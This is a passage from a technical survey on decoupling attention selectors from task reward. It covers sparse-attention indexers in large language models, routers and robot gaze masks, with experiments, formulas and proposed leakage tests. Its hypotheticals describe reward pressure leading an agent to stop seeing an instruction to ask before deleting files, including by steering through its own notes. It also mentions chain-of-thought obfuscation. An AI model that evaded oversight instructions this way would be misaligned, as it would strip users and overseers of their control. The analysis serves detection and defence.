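The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), which applies DeepSeek's method to a model that watches long videos, writes the training objective as a sum:

L_total = L_next-token + λ · L_indexer

Such a sum would usually let the task train the selector, but here the barriers divide it. With φ for the indexer's parameters and θ for the main model's,

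∂L_total/∂φ = λ · ∂L_indexer/∂φ

∂L_total/∂θ = ∂L_next-token/∂θ

so each part follows its own loss even though the code adds them together.

Lai and colleagues tried training without the stop-gradient on the indexer's input. When they gave the indexer's loss a large weight, its gradient sometimes spiked, and the language-modelling loss diverged within a few hundred steps. With a smaller weight, training was stable, but scores on short texts gradually got worse. They suggest that training was simplifying the main model's attention to make it easier to imitate. The stop-gradient fixed both problems.

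### Training selection on the language loss

Some sparse-attention systems train their selection on the task. Lai and colleagues describe one, MoBA, which scores each block of text by the average of its keys. MoBA has no separate loss for selection, so only the language-modelling gradient trains how it selects blocks.

They also tried a different route in a pilot model with about 10 billion parameters. They let the indexer add its own blend of the text to the layer's output, which gave the language-modelling loss a smooth path back to the indexer's scores. They then trained three versions from scratch, with sparse attention from the first step:

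- With only the language-modelling loss, the model kept its ability on short texts but was poor at finding information in long ones.
- With only the imitation loss, and without the extra output, it was better at finding information but worse on short texts.
- With both losses and the extra output, it had the best balance.

The versions differed in more than their losses, so this is not clear evidence that the task loss helps the selector. Lai and colleagues attribute the weakness on short texts to the missing output, which had given the model extra attention capacity. The task-trained version has a different problem, because its indexer learned from the usefulness of the content it passed on itself, not of the blocks it selected for the main attention.

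In a later comparison that included a warm-up stage, the advantage of using both losses mostly disappeared. The version with the extra output scored 66.4 on the general knowledge test MMLU and 77.6 on the math test GSM8K. The version trained only by imitation scored 67.3 and 76.4. Results on images and long texts were also mixed, so Lai and colleagues dropped the extra output. They did not test a selector that learns from the effect of its own selections, for example with REINFORCE.

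Their final model has 109 billion parameters and an indexer trained only by imitation. It reads at most 2,048 tokens at a time. After training on 3 trillion tokens, it performed about as well as a full-attention model with the same training budget, scoring 67.2 against 67.0 on MMLU and 77.5 against 75.0 on 32K-token RULER texts. On a million-token text, it needs 28.4 times less attention computation per token.

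### What the GLM-5 results isolate

GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, uses DeepSeek's method. Its developers first tested the method on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash. They trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps, then trained the indexer and the main model together on 150 billion tokens.

| GLM-4.7-Flash | RULER, 32K texts | RULER, 128K texts |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 92.96 | 79.21 |
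| Only the indexer trained | 90.09 | 71.35 |
| Indexer and main model trained together | 93.45 | 78.86 |

In the middle row, an indexer picks the input for a model trained to read the whole text. The score drops by 2.87 points on 32K texts and 7.86 on 128K texts. The indexer can pick any earlier token, which is why *GLM-5* calls the method "lossless by construction", but the drop on 128K texts shows that it doesn't always pick the right ones.

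Joint training almost eliminated the deficit, leaving 0.35 points on 128K texts. But it changed several things at once. The main model learned to work with only part of the text, the indexer kept learning, and both trained on another 150 billion tokens. Running joint training with the warmed-up indexer frozen would show how much of the recovery came from the main model alone.

These numbers also don't measure how much decoupling hurts performance, because the task loss did not train the indexer directly in any row. Measuring that would require an otherwise identical model whose indexer also learned from the language-modelling loss.

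GLM-5 needed only 20 billion tokens of sparse training to adapt, compared with 943.7 billion for DeepSeek-V3.2. Its results on 128K-token texts were close to those of full attention, though the score rose from 79.7 to 86.0 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages.

After this stage, developers use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, coding and work as an agent. GLM-5's developers freeze the indexer by default during this training, for speed and stability. The reward changes how the main model uses what it reads, but it does not update the indexer's parameters.

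They also found that small inconsistencies in selection can ruin reinforcement learning. One program generates the model's answers and another computes the updates, so the two can select different tokens for the same text. Faster versions of the top-k operation, which do not always return the same tokens, made performance collapse after a few steps. A slower version that always returns the same tokens fixed the problem.

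### A target that moves

Imitation counts as a fixed self-supervised objective if only the formula has to stay fixed. The formula stays the same throughout and contains no term for task success. But the target p_t is the output of the main attention, so it depends on the main model's parameters θ, and the loss is more completely written as L_indexer(φ; θ).

An imitation target changes as the main model changes, unlike the hidden pixels in a reconstruction loss, which are the same whatever the task network has learned. DeepSeek freezes the main model during the warm-up stage, so the target for a given text stays the same. During sparse training, the language-modelling loss keeps changing the main attention, and the indexer learns to match it.

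Imitation therefore passes the reversed-reward test only while the main model's parameters stay fixed, because retraining that model on a reversed reward would probably change the target.

An agent might work from a long file of instructions, one of which is to ask a person before deleting anything. If reward for finishing tasks quickly lowers the main attention's weight on this line from 10% to 2%, but the indexer still gives it 10%, the gradient on the indexer's score for the line is 0.10 − 0.02 = +0.08, and the next training step lowers that score. Once the line falls out of the top 2,048 tokens, the main model can no longer read it in that layer. The task reward has then changed what the indexer leaves out, even though no gradient from that reward reached the indexer's parameters.

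This example is hypothetical, but the route exists wherever an indexer keeps imitating during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2's indexer seems to do this, because the model's post-training uses sparse attention in the same way as the sparse training stage. GLM-5's developers close this route by freezing the indexer, although its input still comes from features that the reward can change.

Imitation removes one kind of task pressure, because the indexer's training signal doesn't depend on whether its own selection led to a better answer. If reading "jar" helps the model predict the next word, training raises the indexer's score for "jar" only if the main attention gives "jar" more weight.

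Developers treat the moving target as a stability problem. Lai and colleagues found that the main attention changes fastest in the first few hundred steps of training, as it shifts from spreading its weight widely to concentrating on a few tokens. An indexer that selects tokens from the start has to follow a "rapidly moving target" while its own selections are still almost random. Those selections direct the main model to uninformative text, which makes the target worse. A warm-up stage with full attention improved results on both short and long texts.

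*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an even longer wait before indexer training. The smaller of its two models used full attention for its first trillion tokens, then had a short indexer warm-up, and used sparse attention for most of the rest of its 32-trillion-token training. This model compresses every four tokens into one entry, and its indexer picks 512 entries at a time.

The same report describes a similar problem in a different selector, the router that chooses which of DeepSeek-V4's specialised subnetworks, called experts, process each token. When training became unstable, the developers computed the router's choices with an older copy of the model's parameters. This made training more stable. The task loss still trained the router, so this was not full decoupling, but it supports the engineering argument that a selector and the network that uses its choices can destabilise each other.

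### Indexers trained on stored targets

Developers can keep the training target fixed by recording it once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* to train an additional indexer for the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model. Every 64 tokens, this indexer predicts which parts of the earlier text the model will need next. The system keeps those parts in fast graphics memory and moves most of the rest to ordinary memory. The model's original indexer then makes a finer selection from what remains in graphics memory.

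To make the labels, Wang and colleagues ran the frozen model on about 10,000 long documents and recorded the original indexer's scores. In each layer, they kept the highest-scoring entries that together held 60% of the total weight. An entry counted as needed if at least three of the 21 layers with an indexer kept it at some point in the next 64 tokens. They then trained the new indexer on these labels without loading the main model. This took about one hour on a single processor.

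This is the most complete separation among these systems, since the main model cannot change in response to the indexer, and the labels cannot change in response to either. With the indexer, the model averaged 77.5 on three sets of long-text tests, compared with 76.9 for the unmodified model, and the stored text took up 13.5% as much graphics memory. Keeping a random 10% of the earlier text averaged 38.7, so the indexer's choices clearly mattered.

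On MRCR, a test that requires information from many parts of a long conversation, the score fell from 76.0 to 48.0. When Wang and colleagues loaded the half of the text that the original model had attended to most, the score fell by only about 2%. Much of the original drop therefore came from how much the indexer retrieved or which parts it chose, not simply from leaving text out.

They name three limiting factors: they did not train the indexer jointly with the main model, they never adjusted the stored keys, and the indexer compares each part of the text with the current token in a very simple way. They suspended the project before they could test these separately, so the 28-point drop does not measure the effect of training the indexer separately from the main model.

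*Multi-layer Indexer* (Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed target to let the indexer and the main attention run at the same time. In DeepSeek's design, each layer's main attention has to wait for that layer's indexer. Here, a layer can use the selection from an earlier layer instead. On DeepSeek-V3.2, this made text generation 20% to 26% faster for a single user, with no retraining.

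Their measurements also show that these models can score similarly with quite different token selections. Their figures imply that neighboring layers share about 59% of their selected tokens in DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 41% in GLM-5. Yet using a neighboring layer's selection during generation changed scores by less than 1% on two test suites. On RULER, the score fell by 2.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and rose by 2.3% for GLM-5. A decoupled indexer that matches full attention on these tests might therefore still choose quite different tokens from an indexer trained on the task.

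Selection matters more when the model has fewer indexers. *IndexCache* reduces computation by removing the indexer from some layers, which copy another layer's selection instead. When Dilbaz and colleagues kept an indexer in only one of every 16 layers of GLM-5, the RULER score fell by 61%, and the model could no longer find any of the numbers hidden in a long text.

They then trained only the remaining indexers, about 0.5% of the model's parameters, to match what the original indexers would have selected. They froze the original indexers, so the target for each text stayed the same. The RULER deficit shrank to 7.4%, and the model found every hidden number again. With an indexer in at least one of every eight layers, the same training brought little benefit and sometimes lowered scores slightly.

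## By what routes does task pressure still get in?

Task reward can influence what a selector picks even when it never updates the selector's parameters. This leakage has seven main routes: layers the selector shares with the task network, training targets from another model, drifting inputs, the training data, developers' choices between versions, the task network's behavior at run time, and later fine-tuning. Every route has at least a partial remedy, but it usually requires more computation or reduces accuracy.

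Much of the evidence comes from routers, which choose the experts that process the input in mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4. A selector instead chooses which part of the input to pass on, but both score a list of options and keep the top few, so they can fail in similar ways.

### Shared layers and statistics

Many selectors take their input from earlier layers that the task network also uses. A stop-gradient on the selector's output keeps the task loss from changing the selector's own parameters, but the loss still reaches the shared layers through the task network.

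Suppose a shared layer multiplies the brightness of the robot's warning lamp by a, and the selector multiplies the result by w to get a score for the door. With a brightness of 1, a = 1 and w = 2, the door scores 2, which is higher than the shelf's 1.5. The lamp does not help the arm grasp cups, so task training lowers a to 0.5. The door now scores 1, and the window turns to the shelf. A selector that is still learning from its own objective can compensate by raising w to 4. But if a falls to 0, the features no longer contain the lamp's brightness, and the door scores 0 whatever the value of w.

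Shared statistics can have the same effect without any gradient. Many networks normalise a feature by subtracting its running average and dividing by its spread. If the lamp reads 10, the average is 6 and the spread is 2, the selector receives 2. If the robot's new behaviour raises the average to 8 and the spread stays at 2, the selector receives 1 for the same lamp.

*Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026) describes a related failure in forecasting models. A router that read the model's internal features collapsed when training also changed the layers beneath it. Switching off a normalisation step improved the fully fine-tuned models by 54% to 61%, which suggests that normalisation caused much of the damage. The paper proposes a router that reads the raw input, on top of a frozen model. This design beat full fine-tuning on all six datasets, though most of the advantage came from the architecture.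 With the same architecture, freezing was best on four datasets, and light fine-tuning won by up to 13% on the other two.

The equivalent remedy for a selector is to give it its own early layers. The system then has to compute two sets of features, and the selector has to learn its own from scratch. The problem is hardest to avoid when one network does everything. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that rewarding a language model only for its outputs can still change its reasoning.

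### Targets from a task-trained model

A selector that learns by imitation, as the indexers in language models do, can inherit task pressure from the model it copies. The KL divergence between the target and the selector's distribution is zero only when the two are equal, so a perfect imitation reproduces every preference that task reward gave the target. *IndexCache* describes an indexer that learns to match several layers at once, so it can inherit preferences from all of them.

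Developers can limit this by taking the target from a model that was not trained on the reward in question. For an indexer, that could be a copy of the main model saved before reinforcement learning. The copy's attention still reflects the language-modelling loss, but not the reward for completing agent tasks.

Computing those targets requires running a second model or storing its attention weights. The targets also become outdated. If reinforcement learning trains the main model to use a new kind of clue, an indexer that copies the old attention may leave that clue out.

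### Inputs that drift

Freezing a selector fixes its parameters, but its selections also depend on its input. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives an exact formula for separating the two influences. Let W be the router's weights, b its bias and h the features it reads, with primes marking their values after a training step. The scores change by

(W′ − W)h + (b′ − b) + W′(h′ − h)

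Freezing the router makes the first two terms zero and leaves W(h′ − h). In the lamp example, w stays at 2 while the feature falls from 1 to 0.5, so the door's score still falls by 1, and w cannot rise to compensate.

*GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect while making a 30-billion-parameter language model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The researchers gave the model text about knowledge it was supposed to keep, and compared the experts that the router picked before and after training. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts in both selections divided by the number in either. If each selection contains eight experts and they share six, the similarity is 6/10, or 0.6.

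| Treatment of the router | Similarity to original selection | Accuracy on retained knowledge | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained freely | 0.43 | 35% | 1× |
| Weights frozen | 0.57 | 32% | 1× |
| Updates constrained | 0.96 | 65% | 1.71× |
| Corrected afterwards | 0.99 | 66% | 1.21× |

Freezing the weights prevented only a small part of the change. The two methods that worked both aim to preserve the router's decisions instead of its weights. The constrained version removes any part of an update that would change which experts the router picks on a sample of text. The corrected version lets training finish, then solves for new router weights that reproduce the original scores from the changed features:

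(W̃ + Δ)X̃ ≈ WX

Here X holds the original features of the sample, X̃ and W̃ are the features and router weights after training, and Δ is the correction. The same method could realign a selector, but only for inputs similar to the sample. The selector could still drop an instruction of a kind missing from the sample.

The experiment also shows why optimisation may favour changing a selection. A freely trained router could meet the forgetting objective by sending questions to experts that could not answer them. When Zhu and colleagues forced the original experts back into use, accuracy on the supposedly forgotten questions rose from 26% to 37%. With constrained updates, it rose only from 24% to 27%.

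*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that freezing the router from the start of reinforcement learning did keep expert loads steady. During 20 steps with a trainable router, the load on the busiest expert rose from 6 to 16 times the average, and the share of nearly unused experts rose from 0.5% to 22%. Restoring only the router's old parameters brought the loads almost back to normal, so most of that imbalance came from changes to the router.

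However, load figures cannot show whether the router made the same decisions, because two experts could swap half their tokens without changing either one's load. Twenty steps of reinforcement learning probably also change a model's features less than the roughly 10,000 steps Zhu and colleagues used.

Another remedy is to freeze everything beneath the selector. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) adds indexers to existing language models and keeps all the original parameters fixed, which closes this route completely. It warns that a model trained to read everything can perform worse when it reads only a selection. *GLM-5* reports such a loss on its longest texts when only the indexer was trained.

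A simpler option may be to place the selector early in the network. *SAME* (2026) trained a model on a series of tasks and found that router drift grew with depth. But the earliest router used its experts almost equally on every task, so it had little specialization to lose. A selector in the same position might also have little basis for choosing well.

### Data gathered by a task-trained agent

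A self-supervised loss can leave out reward while the data it runs on depends on reward. If an agent with policy π collects the training data, the selector minimises

E over x from D_π of L_self(φ; x)

where D_π is the distribution of what that agent encounters. Changing the reward changes π, which changes the data and therefore the best φ.

Suppose looking at a door gives a surprise of 5 when a person is nearby and 0 otherwise, while looking at a shelf always gives 1. A robot that wanders at random has a person nearby in 40% of its frames, so the door averages 2 and a selector trained on this data learns to watch the door. A robot trained to put cups away has learned to work where people rarely come, so it has a person nearby in only 10% of its frames. The door then averages 0.5, and the selector learns to watch the shelf, even though the formula for surprise is the same.

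The surprise-trained gaze in PhysEnv is an example of this dependence. Sahni and Isbell trained it on 500,000 steps recorded from an agent that had already learned the task. They had tried a random policy, but the agent died so quickly that the episodes were too short to learn from. The training data therefore came from an agent that was competent at avoiding the enemies.

The version without pretraining needed no such recordings, but task pressure still gets in by the same route. Training began with random exploration, and as the agent learned from reward, its behavior increasingly determined the selector's inputs.

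Closing this route requires a data collector that does not learn from task reward. Wu and colleagues used random button presses for their Atari masks, and the exploration policy of Keller and colleagues is a more capable alternative. But such collectors give poorer coverage of situations that only a skilled agent reaches. In PhysEnv, random play covered hardly anything beyond the first moments of an episode.

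### The outer loop

Task pressure also gets in whenever developers compare task scores to choose random seeds, settings or when to stop training. These choices form an outer loop around the training itself.

Suppose researchers train 64 selectors on the same surprise objective with different random seeds. They freeze each one, train a task network to use it, and keep the selector whose system scores highest. Although no selector was trained on task reward, the choice among 64 can carry up to log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information about the reward. If the scores follow a bell curve and contain no noise, the best of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If half the variance in the scores is noise, the expected improvement in true quality falls to about 1.7 standard deviations.

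Some of the 64 selectors will happen to look at the door less than others. Their robots see the red lamp less often, keep working and score higher, so the developers are likely to choose one of these selectors.

A single choice among 64 variants carries at most six bits, far less than gradient training can transmit over millions of updates, and it can only pick from variants that chance has already produced. Developers remove that limit if they copy the winner, vary it and choose again. This is a derivative-free search, the method that Tang and Ha used to train a selector on task reward. Ten rounds of choosing among 64 variants can carry up to 60 bits.

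Choices of this kind are routine. For example, Lai and colleagues adopted a warm-up stage for their indexer after it improved benchmark results. That choice affects the training recipe, so its effect is less direct than that of picking a particular trained selector.

### Hidden incentives to change one's own inputs

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that an outer loop can also change the kind of behavior a system learns. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's behavior changes the inputs it later receives. For example, a news recommender that predicts clicks can do better by improving its predictions or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict.

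An incentive is present if a behavior would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the learner would acquire that behavior given unlimited capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. A learner that minimizes only its current error will not learn to change its audience to improve its later accuracy, so that incentive stays hidden. Krueger and colleagues asked whether changing the training method could reveal it without changing the performance measure.

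They built two very simple tests. In the supervised one, the system has to predict two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. If the guess for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number has no variance on the next step, so the system can predict it perfectly. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. A system fails the test if it does this.

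The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. These are the rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, but over time constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −0.5. The agent learns by REINFORCE from its immediate reward alone, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as failing the test because the agent gives up reward now to improve its own future situation.

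Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%, then randomly adjusts the learners' settings. Each learner still learned only from its immediate error or reward, but large populations often failed the tests. Shorter intervals made failure more common because they allowed more rounds of selection.

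Some populations failed even when selection happened after every step and used only the latest reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest the cause is a correlation between an agent's current policy and its last action. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is earning 0 while steady defectors earn −0.5. Selecting the agents with the highest latest reward can therefore favor cooperators.

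Two control experiments supported this explanation and a simpler one, that the outer loop optimises over a longer period. When REINFORCE replaced population-based training as the outer loop, the agents failed only if REINFORCE counted rewards over more than one step. Agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, had no outer loop and considered only immediate reward. They still cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a starting point the researchers chose to make this possible.

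The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step. If one learner makes a sacrifice, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so selection no longer favors the learner that made it. This brought failures close to the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, in which cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

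They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Selecting among 20 recommenders by accuracy made them accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests change more overall. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so weaker systems may not show the problem.

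Context swapping did not help in this simulation. The 20 audiences diverged, so a recommender that moved to another copy served users with different interests. Without population-based training, swapping mainly slowed learning.

A selector can have the same problem because its glimpses affect what the arm does, and so what the camera sees next. An objective that scores only the current glimpse hides any incentive to influence later ones. Choosing selectors by their total score over whole episodes could reveal that incentive, even if the score measures surprise rather than task success.

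The safest remedy is to choose selectors by their self-supervised loss on recorded data, where their choices cannot affect what comes next. Developers then give up the improvement from picking the selector with the best task score, and the selector with the lowest loss is not necessarily the most useful.

### Steering at run time

After the selector is trained and frozen, the task network can still influence what it selects by changing its input. For example, the network might use an arm to move objects in the scene, or write to a memory that the selector reads. Because the task network is trained on task reward, it can learn to produce inputs that make the selector attend to whatever yields the most reward.

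Unpredictable motion easily attracts a surprise-seeking gaze. In Sahni and Isbell's gridworld, for example, the window followed the agent's erratic movements. Suppose the robot's selector would get a surprise of 2 from a glimpse at the door. If the arm shakes a cup unpredictably, the cup might yield a surprise of 3, so the window stays on the cup. The arm keeps earning points because the lamp never comes into view. Reward could therefore train the arm to shake the cup, even though the selector's objective doesn't refer to the lamp.

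Task pressure can reach a language model's indexer in a similar way, because an agent's own notes become part of the text the indexer later selects from. Reward for finishing tasks could favor notes that the indexer scores highly and that push an inconvenient instruction out of the top 2,048 tokens. Neither the cup example nor this one comes from an experiment.

A partial remedy is to give the selector's predictive model the task network's actions, as Sahni and Isbell's memory already does, so that movement caused by those actions stops being surprising. The task network can still steer the selector through actions whose effects the model predicts badly.

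Developers can also give the selector a memory that the task network cannot write to, but then the selector cannot use what the task network has computed. Another option is to reserve some glimpses for a fixed schedule. A robot that looks at the door every tenth glimpse will see the lamp regularly, whatever the arm does, but it uses a tenth of its glimpses on the door even when nothing is happening there.

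### Later fine-tuning

A selector that is fully decoupled when it is built can lose that property later. Sahni and Isbell suggest fine-tuning their surprise-trained gaze on task reward as future work. This is appealing because the gaze would probably become better at the task.

Fine-tuning can change selections considerably. *AME-TS* (2026) fine-tuned forecasting models on sales data and tracked how consistently their routers assigned inputs to experts. In a standard mixture-of-experts model, consistency fell from about 0.73 to 0.40. It stayed high in a model whose router had learned to follow recognisable patterns in the data and was still guided by a pattern predictor during fine-tuning. It remained fairly high even without that guidance, so good pretraining may offer some protection.

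The simplest remedy is to keep the selector frozen and check before each release that its parameters have not changed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that blocking the router's gradient during reinforcement learning made training stable but lowered the best performance the model reached, whereas the MiMo-V2.6 developers saw performance improve normally with a frozen router. A frozen selector's inputs can still drift, so developers need to check its selections as well as its parameters. If they publish the model, anyone who downloads it can fine-tune the selector.

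### Selections that encode the answer

When a selector and a task network train together, the selector can learn to encode the answer in its choice of which parts of the input to pass on. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with L2X, a method meant to explain classifications by showing which parts of the input matter. When the selector could pass on only one pixel of each handwritten digit, the task network still identified the digit with 96% accuracy.

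One pixel contains far too little information to identify a digit. The selector had already recognised the digit and used its choice of pixel to pass the answer to the other network. A choice among the image's 784 pixels can carry up to 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Jethani and colleagues prove that the optimal jointly trained selector picks at most one feature if the input fully determines the answer, there are at least as many input features as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of features selected.

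*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes the same problem in text and calls it degeneration. A selector could pass on the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, and the second network would classify the reviews perfectly without using the words' meaning. In one real example, a beer review compared the drink to swamp water, but a selector that had access to the predicted label passed on only ". looks", "no" and "no".

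Jointly trained selectors can also leave out the information that determined their choice. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If the troponin level is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts whether a patient will die, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the level to choose the image, then pass on the image without the level. A mask that reads the whole camera image could likewise use the robot's warning lamp to choose what to pass on, then mask out the lamp.

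A code requires a selector whose choices vary with the answer and a task network that interprets them. Joint training encourages both. Decoupling removes the pressure on the selector to create a code, but the task network can still learn from any pattern in the choices. For example, if a window trained on surprise tends to follow moving objects, the task network can use the window's position to tell where something is moving. Learning from such patterns is usually harmless and often useful. The other routes can put some pressure back on the selector, as when developers keep whichever of 64 selectors gives the best task score.

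To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator on random masks, which hide each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input. These masks contain no information about the answer, so the evaluator cannot learn a code from them. If a selector's choices work well with the network it was trained with but badly with the evaluator, they probably contain a code. Training a new network on the selector's choices is not a reliable check, because that network can learn the same code.

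Developers could train the task network on random glimpses too, so that it never learns to infer anything from where the window moves. Hassler and colleagues' results suggest this would reduce accuracy.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* offers a different remedy, in which a third network tries to predict the answer from the words the selector leaves out. The selector is penalised if that network succeeds, which forces the selector to pass on the informative words. But the penalty depends on the correct answers, so it would train the selector on the task and undo the decoupling.

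### Twin systems with opposite rewards

Tracing routes one by one can miss some, so developers can also measure leakage directly by extending the reversed-reward test from a loss to a whole system. They would build two systems with the same design, random seeds and self-supervised objective, but train the task networks on opposite rewards. They would then give both selectors the same inputs and compare their selections. If no task pressure gets in, the selections should match.

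The Jaccard similarity that Zhu and colleagues use suits this comparison. If two indexers trained with opposite rewards each pick 2,048 tokens and share 1,536 of them, their similarity is 1,536/2,560 = 0.6. Pairs trained with the same reward provide a baseline, because training runs can also differ by chance. If those pairs also score about 0.6, the test has found no leakage. If they score 0.95, the opposite rewards account for most of the difference.

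Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, use another measure to compare two versions of a router. It is the total variation distance between how often each version uses each expert:

d = ½ Σ_e |u₁(e) − u₂(e)|

where u₁(e) and u₂(e) are the shares of selections that go to expert e. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the versions have no experts in common.

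Two robots can have the same overall shares of glimpses even if they choose differently on every input. Suppose the lamp is red half the time. One robot looks at the door only when the lamp is red, and its twin looks only when it is off. Both spend half their glimpses on the door, so the total variation distance d is 0, but they never make the same choice, so their average Jaccard similarity is also 0. The input-by-input comparison is therefore essential, and d is useful mainly as a summary.

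The test covers only the routes that the developers repeat separately for each twin. If both selectors learn from the same recordings, the comparison cannot detect pressure from the agent that made them. Each twin therefore needs its own data collection, checkpoint selection and fine-tuning, all under its own reward. The developers also have to let the twins run freely, because fixed test inputs cannot reveal steering at run time. A difference that appears only when the twins run freely suggests that the task networks are changing the selectors' inputs.

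If the selections differ on fixed inputs, developers can look for the cause by giving both twins the same selector parameters. If that removes the difference, the leakage is in the selector; otherwise, the difference comes from the features the selector reads. The MiMo-V2.6 developers did something similar when they restored the router's old parameters and left everything else unchanged.

A full test requires at least two complete systems, plus several more for the baseline, and it can still miss influences that both rewards share. For example, both rewards might teach the robot to ignore the ceiling, so a third system trained on random rewards would be useful. Exactly reversing the reward makes little sense for language models, because a model trained to predict the wrong next word would produce nonsense. The twins would instead need workable rewards that differ on one point, such as whether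 an agent should ask before deleting files.

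## How much accuracy does decoupling cost?

Decoupling lowers accuracy when the task depends on something the fixed objective leaves out. In published comparisons, its effect ranges from a gain to complete failure. This depends largely on whether the separately trained part learns about the task in some other way, and on how well its pretraining suits the task. Most of these comparisons test image encoders, which turn an image into features, rather than selectors.

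### When a cost must arise

Let φ_self be the selector's parameters after training on the fixed objective. The cost is the lowest task loss possible with that selector, minus the lowest possible with any selector:

cost = min_θ L_task(θ, φ_self) − min_(θ,φ) L_task(θ, φ)

The second search can choose φ_self, so decoupling can't reach a lower loss than that search's best. The two losses are equal if φ_self passes on everything the task needs. But real training rarely finds the best parameters. A selector that learns from sparse or noisy reward can end up worse than φ_self, so experiments sometimes show a gain from decoupling.

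Suppose the selector is a reconstruction mask like the one Wu and colleagues trained, and the robot's warning lamp is faint. When the lamp turns red, each of its pixels changes by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, giving a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025 per pixel. This is below the threshold δ = 0.01, so the error counts as zero however many pixels the lamp covers. Opening the mask over the lamp would add to the sparsity penalty without reducing the error, so training closes the mask there.

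Now suppose the robot has to stop when the lamp is red and continue when it is off, and the lamp is red half the time. With the mask closed, the task network receives the same input in both cases, so any rule it learns will give the same answer to both and be right 50% of the time. Further training of the task network can't help, because its input doesn't show whether the lamp is red.

Lowering the threshold to 0.001 would include the lamp's error. If the lamp covers 100 pixels, its total error is 0.25, enough to open the mask when the penalty is 0.2. But the slight dimming of the room in the earlier example adds 0.004 to each pixel's squared error, more than the lamp adds. Any threshold low enough to include the lamp's error would therefore also include the error from dimming on a blank wall. Task reward could distinguish the lamp from the wall, because only the lamp affects which action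 is right.

Average accuracy can hide this failure. If only one decision in 100 depends on the warning lamp, a robot that can't see the lamp still scores 99.5% on a benchmark, down from 100%.

The cost shrinks as the selector passes on more of the input. Suppose it divides the image into 144 patches and passes on k of them, and the lamp fills one patch. If the selector's ranking is unrelated to the lamp, the lamp gets through with probability k/144. The robot then decides correctly, and otherwise it guesses:

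accuracy = ½ + ½ · k/144

Accuracy is about 55% when the selector keeps 14 patches, 75% when it keeps 72, and 100% when it keeps all 144, because the lamp is then always included. Accuracy rises more slowly with the number of patches if the task needs several details at once. With 72 patches, the selector keeps both of two unrelated details only about 25% of the time.

### Encoders trained without reward

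A frozen encoder covers the whole image but may represent it too coarsely. A frozen selector usually passes on raw pixels or words, so the task network can still learn its own features from them. Freezing a selector may therefore reduce accuracy less than freezing an encoder if the selector picks the right regions, but later parts of the system cannot recover any region it leaves out.

*Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Satija and Pineau, 2018) tested an early version of the idea. Its encoder learned to reconstruct the current state, predict the next one and infer the action between them, while a stop-gradient kept reward from changing the encoder. Zhang and colleagues report better performance on the original task and good transfer to new ones. Their simulated robots received joint angles and speeds instead of images, so the encoder had little irrelevant detail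 to filter out.

*CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) trained an image encoder to match two different crops of the same observation and to tell them apart from crops of other observations. The encoder normally learned from reward as well, but in one test the researchers stopped the reward gradient before it reached the convolutional layers, which process the image. The layers above them still learned from both signals, so the decoupling was only partial.

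The agents with the barrier came close to the best possible performance on most of the simulated movement tasks. The main exception was the running cheetah task, where the barrier clearly lowered the score. Srinivas and colleagues did not establish why. In a separate test, they found that the cheetah's joint positions and speeds were harder to predict from images than those of simpler robots, so the task may require the encoder to capture more detail.

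### Augmented Temporal Contrast

Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, used no reward to train the convolutional encoder. Their method, Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), instead trains it to recognise which frame comes shortly after another. They describe their agents as the first with a decoupled encoder to match or outperform agents trained end to end, where reward trains every part.

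The method takes a frame and another from a few steps later, and shifts each image by a few pixels at random. The encoder and a small additional network turn the earlier frame into a prediction p. A slowly updated copy of the encoder turns the later frame into a target c. A learned matrix W then gives each pairing of a prediction i with a target j a score:

l_(i,j) = p_i W c_j

Every other target in the training batch serves as a wrong answer. The loss for frame i is

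−log( exp(l_(i,i)) / Σ_j exp(l_(i,j)) )

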